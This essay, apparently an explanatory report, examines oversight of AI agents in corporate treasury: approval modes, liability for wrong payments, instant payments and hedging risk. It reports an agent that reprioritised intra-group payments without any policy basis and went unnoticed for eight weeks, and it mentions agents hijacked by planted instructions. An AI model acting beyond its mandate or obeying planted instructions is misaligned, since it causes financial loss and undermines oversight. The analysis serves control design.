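J.P. Morgan attributes the fast approval to limits the company had authorised beforehand. But nine seconds is only long enough to check that a trade is within its limits, not to call the supplier. A changed invoicing currency can be genuine or a sign that someone has tampered with the payment file. If the change is false, the company will have hedged a debt it doesn't have.

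J.P. Morgan proposes dividing accountability into layers. The builder answers for what the system can do, the risk department for its limits, and a senior manager for the rules that connect them. The agent is accountable through its audit log. This last layer is the weakest, because a log shows what happened but can't repay a loss. The paper also warns that overcautious systems may send people so many exceptions that they approve them without looking.

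Kyriba sells treasury software, including an agent, so it too has an interest in the answer. Kyriba's *Automating Treasury Decisions With AI & Human Oversight* sets out four modes:

| Mode | Who does what | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | A person decides without AI | Restructuring a loan |
| Human-led with AI assistance | The agent drafts and a person approves | Cash forecasts, hedge proposals |
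| AI-executed under human supervision | The agent acts within limits and a person handles exceptions | Matching bank records to the books, flagging odd payments |
| Autonomous within guardrails | The agent runs a stable task and a person audits it periodically | Routine matching, once it has a good record |

Kyriba requires explicit human approval for anything that moves money, even within the agent's scope, so even the last two modes do not let an agent pay on its own. In Kyriba's sample permissions table, a transfer under $1 million between approved companies in the same group needs two approvals. The agent is therefore autonomous mainly in reading, matching and flagging.

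J.P. Morgan's software recommends drawing on a credit line, while Kyriba's table puts that action entirely out of the agent's scope. The officer doesn't have to follow a recommendation, so Kyriba's rule seems stricter than necessary if the officer can question the assumptions behind it. But a company in financial difficulty may be under pressure to accept the first solution it is shown.

### Actual use

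Deployments are much more modest than either account describes. J.P. Morgan cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that half of large global companies had no AI in their treasury departments. In a EuroFinance survey cited by Kyriba, cash forecasting was the most common use for AI, named by 38% of respondents.

The meal-kit company HelloFresh has almost $8 billion in revenue and a treasury team of one director and two staff. According to Kyriba, the team uses Kyriba's agent to find hard-to-match payments, which now takes seconds, and to answer questions about technical documentation. Both uses need only the lowest level of authority. Kyriba gives no error rates, so this example is not evidence of the agent's accuracy.

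In a bolder use, Citi and Ant International have piloted a tool to reduce the cost of currency hedging. Davidovic and Tourpe mention the pilot but report no results.

*Agentic Finance* (Callway and Grevy, 2026), a guide for treasury teams by two Kyriba executives, describes a European company that began using an agent for daily cash planning in late 2025. The agent classified some transfers within the group as low-priority based on past patterns, though no policy called for this. Nobody noticed for eight weeks, and the treasury director learned of it from an auditor. The case is plausible, but the guide doesn't name the company, and some of its examples are anonymised or composite. A limit on payment amounts wouldn't have caught the problem because the agent changed the order of payments rather than their size.

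### Who bears the loss

Settlement is final when the payment system will no longer reverse a payment, even if it was a mistake. The sender can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or may have moved it elsewhere. After mistakenly paying Revlon's lenders, Citibank took more than two years to resolve its dispute with the last of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore places the useful controls before settlement, including confirming large irrevocable batches through a separate channel and requiring an authorisation that the agent cannot hold.

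In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires and similar business payments. It divides the loss from an unauthorised payment roughly as follows:

1. The bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password, a code from a device and a second approver.
2. If that procedure is commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it followed it in good faith and obeyed the customer's written instructions, the customer normally bears the loss.
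3. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the fraudster was not someone it had entrusted with payments, and did not get in through the customer's own systems or through information it controlled.

Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends on the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A customer that declines a safeguard can therefore have to bear the loss from a theft. In 2010, thieves sent $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that had turned down its bank's offer of dual approval. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank in 2014.

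Another appeals court ruled against a bank in 2012, in a case brought by Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank had set its software to ask security questions for every payment above $1. As with approval prompts, the lower threshold weakened the check, in this case by giving malicious software on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers.

Using an agent makes the company's position worse. If the agent sends a wrong payment with its own valid credential, there is no intruder, and the company may well have authorised the payment under ordinary agency law. If an attacker takes over the agent with a planted instruction, the attack came through the company's own systems, so the third step would probably not help the company. It is less clear whether software can count as someone entrusted with payments. A company can improve its position by agreeing written restrictions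 with the bank, such as a list of permitted accounts. A bank that breaks them loses the protection of the second step.

British rules also give no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's limit, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). It points to a possible model in the rules for consumers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. Under those rules, the sending firm must usually reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. A company large enough to have a treasury department would not qualify for reimbursement.

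Supervisors have so far mostly identified the problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) listed payments by agents as a policy question in its March 2026 priorities (Payment Expert, 2026) but changed no rules. UK law requires a customer's explicit consent to each payment, and it is unclear how a general instruction to an agent fits that requirement. In July, FCA executive director Sheldon Mills recommended an "agentic supervisory model", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the United States, bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April. They left out agentic AI because it is changing too quickly, according to *AI in banking*, a blog by the software vendor Backbase.

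### Changed bank details and transfers between own accounts

A change to a supplier's bank details has no amount, so a spending limit can't stop it, but it redirects every later payment. Suppose the parent company pays a supplier $200,000 a month and a fraudster gets the account number changed. If the supplier complains only after two missing payments, the company has lost $400,000 and probably still owes the supplier the money. Under Article 4A, the bank may generally rely on the account number even if the account belongs to someone else, provided the bank doesn't know the name and number conflict.

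By contrast, if the agent moves $5 million to the wrong account within the company, the money is still the company's. At 5% interest, a day's delay in returning it costs about $685.

Calling the supplier on a number the company already had might cost $30 in staff time. If one request in 50 is fraudulent and the call exposes 90% of those, it saves $7,200 on average. Even if only one in 5,000 is fraudulent, it saves $72. The agent could compare the request with past correspondence, but it should not be able to change the supplier register. The Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025) warns that criminals may break into systems to change an agent's payment information.

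Large internal transfers can be risky. Two subsidiaries are separate legal persons, so moving money from one to the other creates a loan, which the lender may lose if the borrower fails. Some countries restrict taking money out again. A thief might also move money to an account with weaker controls before stealing it. These are good reasons for Kyriba to require two approvals for transfers between group companies. They apply much less to transfers between two accounts of one company, in one country and currency, with equally strict controls. An agent could reasonably make those transfers on its own up to a daily total, as long as it can't add to the list of accounts it may use and must leave enough in each account for that day's payments.

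### Instant payments

An instant payment typically reaches the recipient within seconds, at any hour, and is final when it arrives, which leaves little time to recover a mistaken payment. The company can still review the payment beforehand, because it chooses when to send it. If an invoice is due on Friday, the agent can prepare the payment on Wednesday and a person can release it on Thursday.

J.P. Morgan asks who is accountable if an agent moves $340 million at three in the morning and something goes wrong. Waiting until eight to review the payment would cost about $9,700 in interest at 5%, and perhaps nothing if the bank calculates interest by the day. The review would cover that cost if it prevented a total loss once in every 35,000 such payments. Few supplier payments are urgent enough to justify skipping it. For urgent ones, such as a deposit that releases a shipment at the weekend,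 the company can approve the recipient and a maximum amount in advance.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer. Companies that send payments in bulk may opt out, but a company that uses an agent should probably keep the check. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on a model, though it won't catch a fraudster who has opened an account under a convincing name.

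Speed matters more for a hold, so the software should hold the payment first and ask afterwards, as with a suspected takeover of a supplier's email account. In J.P. Morgan's scenario, however, the agent needs approval to hold the suspicious invoice, and Kyriba's sample table requires escalation before the agent suspends a payment. If the agent could hold payments without approval, the company would still have to count the false alarms, since an agent that holds every payroll would do real damage.

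### A late hedge or a wrong one

The exchange rate can move while a hedge awaits approval. If the dollar's value in euros typically varies by 8% over a year of 252 trading days, it typically varies by 8% / √252, or about 0.5%, in one day. A one-day delay therefore typically changes the cost of the $2 million the company owes in euros by about $10,000. The change is as likely to lower the cost as to raise it, so the delay adds risk without raising the average cost.

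A hedge in the wrong direction doubles the company's exposure. Over the 90 days until the machine is due, about 63 of them trading days, the rate typically moves by 4%. That means a gain or loss of $80,000 if the debt is unhedged and $160,000 if the hedge is backwards. An agent that hedged ten times the right amount would leave the company with nine times its original exposure and a typical gain or loss of $720,000.

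However, review delays every hedge to catch errors in only a few. The two effects can be compared by measuring risk as the average squared change in cost, which grows in proportion to the number of days and to the square of the exposure. If one day without a hedge counts as one unit of risk, a backwards hedge adds four units a day because it doubles the exposure, or 252 units over 63 days if nobody notices. If the agent makes that mistake once in 100 hedges, the average added risk is 2.5 units per hedge, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes removes 1.5. On these figures, review reduces the company's risk if it takes less than about a day and a half.

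A delay in approval can still sometimes cost more than a mistake would have. When the Swiss central bank stopped limiting the franc's value in January 2015, the currency rose by roughly 20% against the euro within hours. A company that owed francs worth $2 million and had not yet approved a hedge could have lost about $400,000.

The company can avoid most of the delay by approving the debt instead of the trade. When it orders the machine, someone confirms the amount, the currency and the date. The agent may then buy up to that amount of the currency, in a plain contract with an approved bank, once it has three quotes. A policy engine can check all these conditions. If the agent finds a debt nobody has confirmed, such as one from a supplier that has suddenly changed its invoicing currency, the trade waits until someone has called the supplier.
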